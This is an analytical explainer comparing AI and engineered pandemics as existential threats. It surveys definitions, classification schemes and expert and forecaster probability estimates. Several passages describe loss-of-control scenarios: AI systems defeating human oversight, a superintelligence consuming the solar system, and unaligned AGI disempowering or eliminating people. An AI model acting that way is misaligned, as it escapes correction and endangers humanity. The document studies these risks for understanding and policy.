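# AI and engineered pandemics compared as existential threats

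## What exactly is being compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered disease are two of the hazards that researchers name most often when they ask what could end human civilisation or the human species. An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism that people have deliberately altered or designed. An engineered pandemic is a worldwide epidemic caused by such an organism, whether someone released it on purpose or it escaped by accident. Concerns about AI are broader, covering both people who use AI systems to do harm on a vast scale and AI systems that act against human interests and that nobody manages to stop.

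Neither disaster has happened, so anyone who compares them has to work from arguments, smaller events and forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and generalists put probabilities on threats to humanity. But a probability is unclear if the event it refers to is poorly defined, and "catastrophe", "superbug" and "AI risk" can each mean several things, some of which would kill thousands of times more people than others.

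### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he applied the term to threats that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He arrived at this definition by grading risks on their scope (how many people they affect) and their intensity (how badly), with probability as a separate measure. A global disaster can be horrific but still "endurable" in his sense if humanity could eventually recover from it. His examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years.

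Human extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the simpler definition that equates the two and finds at least two faults in it. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* lists three other kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity might survive but never reach technological maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover. It might reach maturity in a form that is dismal and cannot be fixed. Or it might reach a good position and then permanently ruin it. Large numbers of people could be alive in all three cases.

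"Global catastrophe" is vaguer. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the term has no single precise definition, and most writers use it loosely for an event of worldwide harm. Forecasters need to be able to tell whether the event occurred, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, set numerical thresholds. According to the institute and its co-author Bridget Williams, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described both as types of existential catastrophe in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. That is looser than Bostrom's usage, in which the death of a tenth of humanity is existential only if something permanent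 follows from it.

Take one event of that size. A new disease kills a tenth of humanity in two years and then burns out. The world has a little over eight billion people, so more than 800 million die. This easily meets the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. It is nowhere near extinction, since the survivors outnumber the 5,000 line by more than a million to one. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on the following decades, and small changes to the story move it from one column to another:

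| Event | Global catastrophe (a tenth dead within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 left) | Existential catastrophe (Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disease kills a tenth of humanity in two years; the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No |
| The same deaths, spread evenly over thirty years | No | No | No |
| A tenth die in two years and civilisation never recovers | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems take permanent control and ruin humanity's prospects; few people die | No | No | Yes |
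| Everyone dies within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is less artificial than it looks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed perhaps a fifth of the world's people, but over a few decades, so it is unclear whether any event in recorded history would meet the five-year limit.

The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineered disease has a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century, and that one such disaster in a hundred goes on to kill everyone. Suppose AI has only a 2% chance of killing a tenth, but one such disaster in four goes on to kill everyone. The disease then ranks first as a global catastrophe, at 4% against 2%, while AI ranks first as an extinction risk, at 0.5% against 0.04%. The ranking reverses because the two hazards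 have different extinction-to-catastrophe ratios. This ratio is a hazard's probability of extinction divided by its probability of catastrophe, here 1 in 100 for the disease and 1 in 4 for AI.

How much the reversal matters depends partly on values. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all later generations. He believed most people would disagree. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10 million billion lives of normal length could follow. Readers who count those lives will care mostly about the extinction column, while those who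 think mainly of people now living may reasonably care more about the catastrophe column.

The fourth row of the table affects the comparison differently, because AI could in principle cost humanity its future while most people stay alive, and a survey that measures only deaths would miss this. A pathogen does its damage by making people ill, so a death count captures most of what is frightening about it, though not a collapse that follows. Bostrom's formal definition complicates the comparison in the other direction, because it refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which would arguably include a machine that replaced humanity. But he takes little comfort from successors in general, writing that intelligence may be necessary for a future worth having but is not sufficient.

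### Natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks

A pandemic counts as engineered if the organism that causes it was altered, however it reached the public. Both natural and altered organisms may pass to people from animals, escape in a laboratory accident, or spread because somebody released them. A laboratory can accidentally release an entirely natural virus, and an army can spread a natural disease on purpose. Japan used biological weapons against China during the Second World War, as Williams notes, decades before genetic engineering existed. Neither an accident nor an attack of this kind would count as an engineered pandemic, but a pandemic caused by an altered organism that leaked from a well-meaning research project would.

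The tournament's organisers asked separate questions about engineered and non-engineered pathogens, about laboratory escapes, and about the use of biological weapons by states and by others. Sometimes the evidence does not settle where an outbreak began, and Williams gives Covid as the example. For escapes, the organisers dealt with this by counting fractions of an event. If a panel of experts thinks there is a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, that outbreak adds 0.3 to the total.

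The main reason to separate natural from engineered disease is that history provides some evidence about the risk from natural disease but very little about the risk from engineered disease. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom takes this as a reason to doubt that one of them will cause our extinction in the next hundred. This record is not a perfect guide even for natural disease. Forecasters in the tournament pointed out that dense populations and constant travel help an outbreak spread, while vaccines and surveillance help contain it. But humanity has no long record of surviving either organisms that people design or AI.

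Careful laboratory work reduces the risk of an accidental pandemic, but it does nothing to stop a group that wants to cause one. Even researchers who mean no harm can create a dangerous pathogen. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers working on pest control accidentally produced an animal virus far more lethal than they had intended. Not every biological attack threatens a pandemic, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes toxins in its definition of a biological weapon, and even a deadly toxin does not spread from one victim to the next.

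### The two meanings of "superbug"

In medicine, a superbug is a bacterium that resists antibiotics. In popular writing about the end of the world, the word often means an engineered pathogen, frequently a virus, which antibiotics would not affect. Readers of both can easily conclude that antibiotic resistance is an early stage of a world-ending pandemic.

Drug-resistant bacteria are a different problem from engineered pandemics because nobody designs them. Bacteria have long developed resistance to drugs, and heavy use of antibiotics in patients, animals and food speeds this up, according to CBS News' *Drug-resistant superbugs' spread surging, World Health Organization warns*. The World Health Organization (WHO) found resistance in one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide in 2023.

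The WHO estimates that antimicrobial resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and contributed to nearly five million (UN News, 2025). The direct deaths alone exceeded those from either HIV or malaria that year (Science News, *Antimicrobial resistance is a leading cause of death globally*). Shukla gives similar figures for 2021: 1.14 million deaths directly due to resistance and 4.71 million linked to it, out of 7.7 million deaths from bacterial infection. The higher figure in each pair includes deaths in which resistance played a part but may not have been decisive.

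These numbers are small compared with the survey thresholds, though. If the higher 2021 figure held for five years, about 24 million people would die, and the tournament's definition of a global catastrophe requires roughly thirty-five times as many deaths. A complete loss of antibiotics would make surgery and childbirth much more dangerous, but humanity lived without antibiotics until the twentieth century. Resistance is still a serious problem, since it kills people every year and no engineered pandemic has yet killed anyone. A forecast about engineered pathogens therefore shouldn't be read as covering resistant infections in hospitals, and a health ministry could sensibly spend more on resistance without thinking it a threat to the species.

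### Misuse, loss of control and everyday harm

"AI risk" also needs to be broken down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" effects of wide adoption, and warns that these categories overlap. For threats to human survival, the most important distinction is between misuse and loss of control.

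Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an AI system, which may be doing exactly what its user asked. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend and that people cannot correct or stop. In an early illustration from Bostrom, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody in this example intends harm, so a law against malicious use would not have helped.

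The *International AI Safety Report* says that such a loss of control would require three conditions at once. AI systems would need abilities that could defeat human oversight, a tendency to use those abilities that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is and how bad it would be, and the outcomes that some of them take seriously range from the marginalisation of humanity to its extinction. In a "passive" version, people and institutions hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back, without any system evading human control. This would be hard to place on any scale that counts deaths.

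Most of the harm AI does today is not an extreme case of either kind. Criminals clone the voice of a relative or an executive and talk the victim into a bank transfer. Chatbots give bad medical advice. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Voice-cloning fraud counts as misuse, as would an AI-assisted attack on a whole population, because the term covers harm that someone intends, whatever its size.

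A count of AI incidents is limited evidence about existential risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to the end of August 2026, rates misuse and crime, damage to the information people rely on, and failures in critical systems as the risks already most visible in practice. It rightly treats evidence and severity as separate questions. We can learn from a thousand recorded frauds that fraud is common, but we can learn little from them about whether an AI system could escape human control, and even less from the absence of a recorded extinction.

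The line between misuse and loss of control can also blur. A person might set a system on a destructive task and then be unable to stop it. A pathogen that an AI system helped design belongs on both sides of the larger comparison, since it kills through disease but originated partly with AI.

### More probable, more lethal, harder to prevent

Someone who calls AI the pessimistic case may be making any of three claims: that an AI catastrophe is more probable than an engineered pandemic, that it is more lethal once it has begun, or that it is harder to prevent. The first two are connected by simple arithmetic. Where extinction comes by way of a global catastrophe,

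P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given catastrophe).

Calling one catastrophe "more probable" is a claim about the first factor on the right, while calling it "more lethal once begun" is a claim about the second, the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio. A person can consistently think one factor is high and the other low. An epidemiologist might expect an engineered pandemic sooner than any AI disaster, but think that some people would always survive a disease, while a hostile machine could hunt for the survivors. She thinks AI is less probable and more lethal. Her colleague might expect AI to cause a vast accident within decades, perhaps through failures in power and food supply, but expect humanity to survive it. He thinks AI is more probable and less lethal. Both could say they are more worried about AI, even though they disagree about both factors.

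Difficulty of prevention is separate from both, because it concerns how far the probability would fall if people made a serious effort. A third person might think that AI and engineered disease are equally likely to cause a catastrophe and equally deadly, but that governments know roughly what to do about laboratories and have no idea what to do about AI. She accepts only the last of the three claims. Someone else might think an AI catastrophe is likelier and deadlier as things stand, but would be easy to avert if the few companies at the frontier agreed to stop.

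The third sense is also in tension with the ordinary idea of a priority. Bostrom wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if human action can significantly raise or lower its probability. By that standard, spending on a danger that nobody can do anything about is a poor use of money, however grim the danger is.

Published forecasts seldom isolate the third sense. The tournament asked for all-things-considered probabilities, which Williams lists as a limitation because forecasters had to make their own assumptions about which policies governments would adopt. A forecaster might give two hazards 1% each, one because it is unlikely whatever anyone does, and the other because they expect an expensive and successful defence. The second figure would be far too low if that defence never came.

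## How do surveys of existential threats group AI and engineered pathogens?

Estimating the probability of a threat requires first deciding what that threat includes. Since 2000, authors have grouped hazards in four main ways: by the technology involved, by whether anyone intends the harm, by how the victims would die, and by how bad the outcome would be. Few lists use only one of these. Some place AI and engineered disease together, while others place them far apart, and a pathogen that people design with the help of an AI system could fit into almost any category.

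### The first lists, 2000 to 2008

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, put the two dangers in a single class in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. The class was genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, which for him included machines more intelligent than people. He contrasted these with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, which had mostly required rare materials, large facilities and government funding. He thought the new technologies would require little beyond knowledge, so a small group or even one person might use them to kill on a huge scale. Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism or a self-reproducing robot could also go on multiplying after its maker had lost control of it.

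Joy's contrast between old and new dangers has a weakness, because biology appears on both sides. A contagious germ multiplies whether or not anyone has altered it, so self-replication doesn't separate the new biological danger from the old one. Self-replication also fits robots badly, because a robot would need mines, factories and power to build more robots. It fits software better, since anyone with enough computers can copy a program quickly, but an AI system might do great harm without copying itself.

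Because Joy saw AI and genetics as parts of one danger, he proposed one remedy, which he called relinquishment. Researchers would give up certain lines of inquiry altogether. His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States renounced and an international treaty then banned. If AI and genetics don't belong together, the same remedy may not work for both.

In *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper that defined the term, Bostrom instead sorted disasters by outcome into four kinds. A "bang" is a relatively sudden extinction, whether accidental or deliberate. The other three, "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", roughly match the stalled, dismal and ruined futures described earlier.

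Bostrom counted a genetically engineered biological agent only as a "bang", his term for a sudden disaster that causes extinction. He listed AI twice, because a badly programmed superintelligence might kill everyone and a flawed one might instead trap its creators' descendants in a poor future. He also tried to rank the bangs roughly by probability, placing superintelligence immediately above the engineered agent and natural disease several places lower. He said he meant the ranking as a basis for discussion, so a gap of one place doesn't mean much. The double listing is more informative, because it shows that AI might ruin the future without causing extinction, a risk that engineered disease doesn't obviously pose. However, Bostrom's scheme has no place for a plague that kills a billion people but from which the rest recover.

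The astronomer Martin Rees was more interested in why a disaster might happen. The American subtitle of his 2003 book, *Our Final Hour* (*Our Final Century* in Britain), included the words "terror, error, and environmental disaster". His clearest examples of terror and error came from biology. He offered to bet $1,000 that by 2020 an instance of "bioterror" or "bioerror" would have killed a million people. Covid had killed more than that by the end of 2020, so the outcome of the bet depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which nobody has settled. Rees also discussed intelligent machines, but as a more distant prospect.

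The academic volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, also divided hazards by intent. It grouped them into risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. The chapter on AI, by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, went under unintended consequences because he was concerned with machines whose makers had mistakenly given them the wrong goals. The chapter on biotechnology went under hostile acts, beside nuclear terrorism.

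Placing AI under unintended consequences and engineered pathogens under hostile acts makes the two dangers look more different than they are. People can use AI with hostile intent, and a laboratory can release an engineered organism by mistake. The editors' treatment of natural disease is stranger. They placed ordinary plagues and pandemics with AI, under unintended consequences, and kept "nature" for volcanoes, asteroids and exploding stars. There is a case for this, because travel and farming affect how diseases emerge and spread. But it groups natural disease with AI rather than with engineered disease, even though natural and engineered disease would look much more alike in a hospital ward.

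### Later lists by foundations, philosophers and governments

The influential 2015 report *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* sorts dangers mainly by whether they are familiar or emerging. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote it for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that promotes international cooperation on such risks. The report lists global pandemic as a "current" risk, along with nuclear war and extreme climate change. It lists synthetic biology, the design of organisms for human purposes, as an "emerging" risk, along with nanotechnology and AI. Asteroids and supervolcanoes form a third group, and bad global governance forms a fourth.

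Pamlin and Armstrong grouped engineered disease with AI and apart from natural disease, roughly as Joy did. They did so mainly because the emerging technologies are new and lack the historical record that natural disease has. However, they considered AI unusual because they thought a highly intelligent AI with the wrong goals was more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divided existential risks into natural risks, risks from existing human activity (such as nuclear weapons and climate change) and future risks, which included both pandemics and AI. He estimated the risk from naturally arising pandemics, engineered pandemics and "unaligned" AI separately, and rated AI the highest of all the risks. An unaligned system is one whose goals conflict with human interests, so that estimate covers loss of control, while most misuse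 falls under other categories. If terrorists use an AI system under their control to design a disease, the risk belongs under engineered pandemics.

Ord used the term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily being one itself. His main example was war between great powers, which could lead to the use of weapons that nobody would otherwise have built. AI could likewise be a risk factor for pandemics while also being a direct threat. Calling AI a risk factor is clearer than asking whether an AI-designed plague is "really" an AI risk, since the plague can be both an AI risk and a pandemic risk.

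In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It contains some of the best-known wording on the subject but doesn't classify the risks it names. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...".

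The statement uses pandemics as a loose benchmark, since it doesn't distinguish natural from engineered disease. Most readers in 2023 would have thought of Covid, which governments did treat as a priority. The word "extinction" applies only to AI, so somebody could sign the statement while believing that a pandemic was far more likely than an AI catastrophe, or that no pandemic could kill everyone. The statement is about how much attention AI deserves, and people who quote it as evidence that AI and pandemics are equally dangerous are reading too much into it.

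The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) puts disease in a single category again. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND wrote it after Congress passed a law requiring the American government to study such risks. It covers six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and AI. The pandemic category includes both natural and synthetic diseases, which makes sense for an agency that has to plan hospital beds and vaccine supplies, since a patient needs much the same care either way. RAND's researchers treat AI both as a hazard itself and as something that could amplify other hazards, including pandemics.

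*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin et al., 2018) proposes describing each scenario by the critical system that breaks down, the way the harm spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or contain it. An engineered pandemic and a natural one might match closely on the first two and differ only in how prevention failed. An AI catastrophe has no fixed description in this framework, because an AI system could kill people in different ways, including through infection, hunger or the breakdown of power supplies.

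The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only risks from AI, which it divides into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts biological and chemical weapons under misuse, along with fraud and cyberattacks, and loss of control under malfunctions, along with the everyday unreliability of current systems. It therefore explains how AI might help someone make a weapon, but doesn't compare that danger with the danger from people who don't need AI's help.

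### The Lancet Commission's seventeen threats

The newest of these lists comes from the Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which the medical journal *The Lancet* announced in December 2022. Its co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. They launched the report at the World Health Summit in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

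AI seems to have been a late addition to the Commission's list of threats. IHME (2022) named pandemics, climate change, conflict, demographic change, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance as threats the Commission would study, and allowed for others to emerge. UNFPA later described AI as one of the emerging themes under consideration. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a CSIS page for an interview with Murray, called malicious use a "wildcard" while the Commission still planned to present its report at the Munich Security Conference in February.

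In the final version, the Commission attributes "extinction potential" to only two of seventeen threats, AI and nuclear conflict (including the famine that would follow it). *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the other fifteen. Eight concern personal health: obesity, smoking, high blood pressure, alcohol, poor mental health, unhealthy ageing, childhood malnutrition and drug-resistant infection. Six concern society or the environment: income inequality, low educational attainment, the decline of health aid, conventional war, air pollution and climate change. The last is naturally occurring pandemics.

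These threats are an odd mix, and the commissioners knew it. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that Kanem told the launch audience the definition of a threat was "deliberately inclusive". According to HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία*, a threat had to be capable of destroying at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100, there had to be enough data to model it, and governments had to have real scope to act on it.

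The commissioners left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes as too unlikely this century. They also left out mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Dockrill explains that nobody has made such an organism, and the commissioners thought it too early to quantify the danger.

It isn't obvious why AI passed this test and mirror life didn't. No AI attack of global magnitude has happened either, as the Commission acknowledges in CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. The most likely explanation is that forecasters had already supplied probabilities for AI. That is a practical reason to include AI in the model, but it doesn't show that AI is more dangerous than mirror life.

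The commissioners' "malicious use" category covers more than its label suggests. They describe several ways people might use AI to do harm: designing bioweapons, using nuclear weapons that AI controls, and attacking hospitals and banks with ransomware. But Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes their "final pathway" as "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". In this scenario, AI systems adopt subgoals that lead them to disempower or eliminate people, without any human malice. Ord's AI entry consists entirely of this danger, and the *International AI Safety Report* treats it separately from misuse. Anyone who takes the Commission's heading literally will therefore misunderstand what its AI figure covers.

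The Commission places bioweapons that attackers design with AI under its AI entry, while its pandemic entry covers only natural outbreaks. That leaves no obvious place for an engineered pathogen that people make without AI, or for one that leaks from a laboratory. By contrast, AI-controlled nuclear weapons appear twice. The Commission counts them as a pathway for malicious AI and also lists "AI deployment of nuclear weapons" among the ways a nuclear conflict could begin.

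### What 10.4 billion DALYs means

The Commission measured every threat in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. A person who dies forty years early adds about forty DALYs, and each year lived with a disabling illness adds a fraction of one. Covid caused about 500 million DALYs, according to Kanem, so the Commission's minimum of one billion equals about two such pandemics.

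For each threat, the researchers modelled a better and a worse plausible future between 2025 and 2100. They call the gap between the two the "amenable" burden, meaning the loss that policy could still prevent. For malicious AI it is about 10.4 billion DALYs, or roughly 21 Covid pandemics. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* reports 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths for nuclear conflict, and adds that the estimates account for both the impact and the probability of these events.

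Multiplying deaths by probability makes an unlikely disaster comparable with a steady one, but the result is an average, not a forecast of the death toll. The figure of 133 million deaths from nuclear war could represent a 2% chance of a war that kills 6.65 billion people or a certainty of 133 million deaths, which most people would regard as very different prospects. The calculation combines the previous section's "more probable" and "more lethal once begun", and a reader can't recover either from the total.

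The result also depends heavily on whose probability is used. With no historical record, the commissioners relied on experts and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. Anderson reports that the superforecasters put the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and the AI specialists put it at 3%. He traces both figures to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, for which the institute published medians of 0.38% and 3%. The Commission therefore reused existing forecasts, which were made before ChatGPT was released and cover extinction from AI in general, not malicious use specifically.

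The expected loss from AI depends heavily on which group's forecast is used. As a simplified calculation, suppose that eight billion people die at once and each loses forty years of healthy life, for a total of 320 billion DALYs. The expected loss is then 9.6 billion DALYs at the specialists' 3% and about 1.3 billion at the superforecasters' 0.4%. The Commission's model is more complicated, since it compares two futures and isn't limited to extinction. But replacing the specialists' forecast with the superforecasters' would still take AI from one of the larger threats on the list to one barely above the minimum. According to CNN, the Commission noted a "wide divergence" between forecasters.

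DALYs are an odd measure of extinction. Dockrill gives the Commission's baseline forecast for all disease and injury from 2025 to 2100 as 246 billion DALYs. The sudden death of everyone alive, at 320 billion in the simplified calculation, is only about a third worse than those 75 years of ordinary ill health, because people who are never born lose no healthy years. The Commission even expects better education to reduce the burden of disease partly by slowing population growth. For someone who shares Parfit's view of extinction, the total leaves out most of what matters, and the separate label of "extinction potential" only partly makes up for this omission.

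An amenable burden is one that policy could reduce, so a danger that nobody could reduce would score zero, however severe. A high score for AI means that the commissioners see a large difference between handling it well and handling it badly. The score also does not show that AI is harder to prevent than other threats.

Comparisons with the other entries also need care. CNN says the AI figure is about the same as those for natural pandemics and obesity, but Dockrill gives obesity 23.1 billion DALYs, more than twice the AI figure. The obesity estimate is also based on far more data. Because the researchers calculated each threat separately, adding the burdens would count some losses twice.

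According to an editorial in *The Lancet*, the aim is to prompt action, not to rank the threats. But the presentation suggests a ranking. The commissioners drew the threats as a pyramid, and the World Health Summit's page *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* gives the launch session's subtitle as "A New Framework for Prioritizing Action in a World of Diverse Threats". It is hard to set priorities without some kind of ranking. Still, the list can't support the claim that AI outranks engineered disease, because engineered disease has no entry of its own and part of it is counted in the AI total.

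### Filing a single attack

Suppose a small group uses an AI system to help design a pathogen and then releases it. The group intends the harm, AI contributes some of the skill, and the victims die of an infection. Each scheme would classify this case mainly by a different one of these facts.

| Scheme | Where the attack goes | What a reader could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Joy (2000) | Genetics, in the same class as robotics | Which of the technologies most needs restricting |
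| Bostrom (2002) | A "bang", if it ends humanity | AI's contribution, and any attack from which people recover |
| Rees (2003) | Terror | Where the attackers got their skill |
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | Hostile acts | The link to AI, which has its chapter in another part of the book |
| Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) | Synthetic biology | How much the response would resemble that to a natural pandemic |
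| Ord (2020) | Engineered pandemics | AI's contribution, unless the reader treats it as a risk factor |
| RAND (2024) | Severe pandemics | That somebody designed the disease and meant to spread it |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | Misuse | Similar attacks by people who do not use AI |
| Lancet Commission (2026) | Malicious use of AI | That doctors would face an outbreak of disease |

Changing one fact about the attack at a time shows what each scheme depends on. If the group works without AI, most of the classifications stay the same, but the attack no longer falls within the *International AI Safety Report* and has no clear place in the Lancet Commission's list. If the pathogen escapes by accident before the group can use it, the event counts as error rather than terror in Rees's scheme, while RAND's category doesn't change. If an AI system arranges the release in pursuit of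 its own aims, the event counts as unaligned AI rather than an engineered pandemic in Ord's scheme. It stays in the same category in the Commission's scheme, which includes loss of control under "malicious use".

Each grouping suits a different purpose. Police and intelligence services need to know who intends harm, while health ministries need to know what will make people ill. A regulator of AI companies has good reason to collect everything that their products could make worse. Comparing figures from lists made for different purposes can be misleading. Ord's AI entry leaves out most AI-assisted bioweapons and the Lancet Commission's includes them, so the two figures would differ even if Ord and the Commission agreed about every underlying danger. A fair comparison of AI with engineered disease has to list AI-assisted pathogens separately, or at least state which side they are counted on.

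## What probabilities do experts and forecasters give to each?

Few people have estimated the risks from both AI and engineered disease by asking the same question about each, and nearly all of those comparisons date from before 2023. The estimated probability of human extinction is usually higher for AI, by a factor ranging from about two to more than thirty. In one poll, however, respondents thought engineered disease was more likely than AI to cause lower death tolls.

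### Estimates from 2008 to 2021

In July 2008, attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median answers. For superintelligent AI, the medians were 10% for at least a million deaths, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for extinction. For the largest engineered pandemic, the medians for the same outcomes were 30%, 10% and 2%.

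Participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but they thought AI was two and a half times as likely to kill everyone. They estimated the total number of people AI might kill, over any number of incidents, but only the deaths from the single worst engineered pandemic. That difference should have raised the AI figures for a million and a billion deaths, yet participants still thought pandemics were more likely to kill that many. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many people answered, and they warned that some of the blank answers they left out might have meant zero.

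Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report is less helpful. It estimates the chance of an "infinite impact" within a century, meaning either the end of all human life or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It gives AI a range of 0 to 10%. Later compilers disagree about its figure for synthetic biology. Williams lists 0.01% for biological risk, while Aird (2020), who built a database of published estimates, lists 0.0001% for synthetic biology. Even with the larger figure, the estimate for AI ranges from zero to a thousand times the biological risk.

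Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are the best known. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. His question was broader than the Oxford one, since an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. He said his numbers were meant only to show the right order of magnitude. His estimate for AI is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, a gap of less than an order of magnitude, so his ranking of the two is much less secure than his view that both are far more dangerous than natural pandemics.

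James Fodor, a critic of Ord's estimates, also rated AI a greater risk than engineered pandemics. Aird records his figures as 0.05% for unaligned AI and 0.0002% for extinction from engineered pandemics. Both are much lower than Ord's, but the AI figure is 250 times the pandemic one. (A later table by Hadshar gives Fodor's AI figure as 0.0005%, which is probably 0.05% written as a fraction, 0.0005, with a percent sign added by mistake.) Fodor considered only one route to an AI disaster and asked readers not to take his figures very seriously.

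Users of the forecasting website Metaculus also rated AI higher. Hadshar lists their figures for AI by 2100 as 3.99% for a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity and 1.9% for extinction or near-extinction. For biological risk, Williams lists a 2021 figure of 0.17% for the world's population falling by more than 95%. The AI and biological figures may date from different times, and these forecasts change as people join or revise their views.

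Metaculus also shows why most of these surveys report medians. In July 2019, according to Aird, the median forecast of the chance that no humans would be alive in 2100 was 1%, but the mean was 8% because a minority of forecasters were very pessimistic.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the most thorough comparison so far. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had earned the label in a 2015 study or had since done very well in short-term tournaments run by the company Good Judgment. The experts came from several fields, and the organisers reported the forecasts of specialists in each field separately. About 30 experts answered as AI specialists and 14 as biological risk specialists. Eight of those 14 were graduate students.

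Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then placed superforecasters in online groups with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later they mixed the two. Teams wrote up the best arguments for high and low forecasts, and members could revise their forecasts throughout.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for questions that ran beyond 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted best scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments. Even so, Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

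The median superforecaster's final estimate was a 2.13% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction. The AI specialists' medians were 12% and 3%. The Lancet Commission later reused both extinction figures. Both groups gave much lower chances of extinction by 2030, which Hadshar reports as 0.0001% for the superforecasters and 0.02% for the specialists.

The organisers' funders worried about "information hazards", meaning that explaining how a pathogen might kill billions could give somebody ideas. So the organisers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked them in separate surveys before and after it, in which participants gave numbers without written reasons. Unlike the AI forecasts, the forecasts for the worst pandemics didn't follow months of argument on the subject.

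Williams reports that in the later survey, the superforecasters' median probabilities for engineered pathogens were 0.8% for a catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction, and the biorisk specialists' were 3% and 1%. For natural pathogens, the superforecasters' medians were 1% and 0.0018%, and the specialists' were 0.85% and 0.01%. The extinction figures often quoted from this tournament for "biological risk", 0.012% and 1.01%, are sums of the engineered and natural medians, and most of each sum comes from engineered pathogens. The distinction between engineered and natural pathogens matters much more for catastrophes, because the superforecasters thought natural pathogens slightly more likely to cause one.

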